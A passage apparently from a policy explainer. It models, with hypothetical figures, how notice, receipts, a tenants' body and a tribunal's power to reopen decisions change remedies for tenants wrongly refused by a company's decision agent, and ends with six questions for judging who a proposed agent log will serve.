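Which step matters most depends on the design. Under request-only access it is notice, because telling everyone that the record exists would raise the number of remedies from three to 15, more than perfecting any other single step. Once everyone has a receipt, the power to reopen a decision matters most. If everyone who found the mistake obtained a remedy, the number would rise from 30 to 120. Making the receipts clear enough for everyone to understand would raise it only to 75. The tenants' body also depends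 on the power to reopen decisions. If the tribunal helped only 25% of the 240, the number of remedies would fall from 186 to 66.

Receipts matter little once the tenants' body exists. Without them, the total would drop only from 186 to about 181, so a legislature that could afford just one of the two should choose the tenants' body's search. Receipts would matter more if the tenants' body lost most of its funding and found only 40 mistakes. The total would then be 56 with receipts and about 33 without them. Receipts also help the tenants' body check the logs, because an applicant whose receipt matches no entry has found a gap.

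The totals would change with different guesses, and the model leaves out some drawbacks. If a tenth of the 2,700 people whom the company rightly refused also objected, the tribunal would have to read 270 unfounded claims. The model also counts compensation as a success, though most applicants would rather have the flat. The law could protect their chance of getting it by making the landlord hold it for three days when an applicant disputes a record. For a flat let at $1,600 a month, that would cost the landlord about $160 each time, which he might pass on in rent.

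### Questions to ask about a proposed log

Six questions are usually enough to tell whom an agent log will serve, whether a new law requires it or a company promises it.

1. **Who can order a new decision, and how quickly?** If nobody can, the log will mostly help the company and its regulator, however good it is.
2. **Does the person affected learn what counted against her without having to ask?** A right that begins with a request will mainly help people who already have a lawyer.
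3. **Can someone she trusts search across many cases?** If only the company can, each victim will see a single piece of bad luck.
4. **Who appoints and pays whoever holds the log?** A custodian that depends on the company for its income is not very independent.
5. **What may nobody use the log for?** Without firm limits, a record of the agent's mistakes can become a way to rank staff or screen tenants.
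6. **What happens if the record is missing?** If the person who complains loses, the company gains by keeping less. If the company has to prove that its decision was right, it has a reason to keep the evidence.
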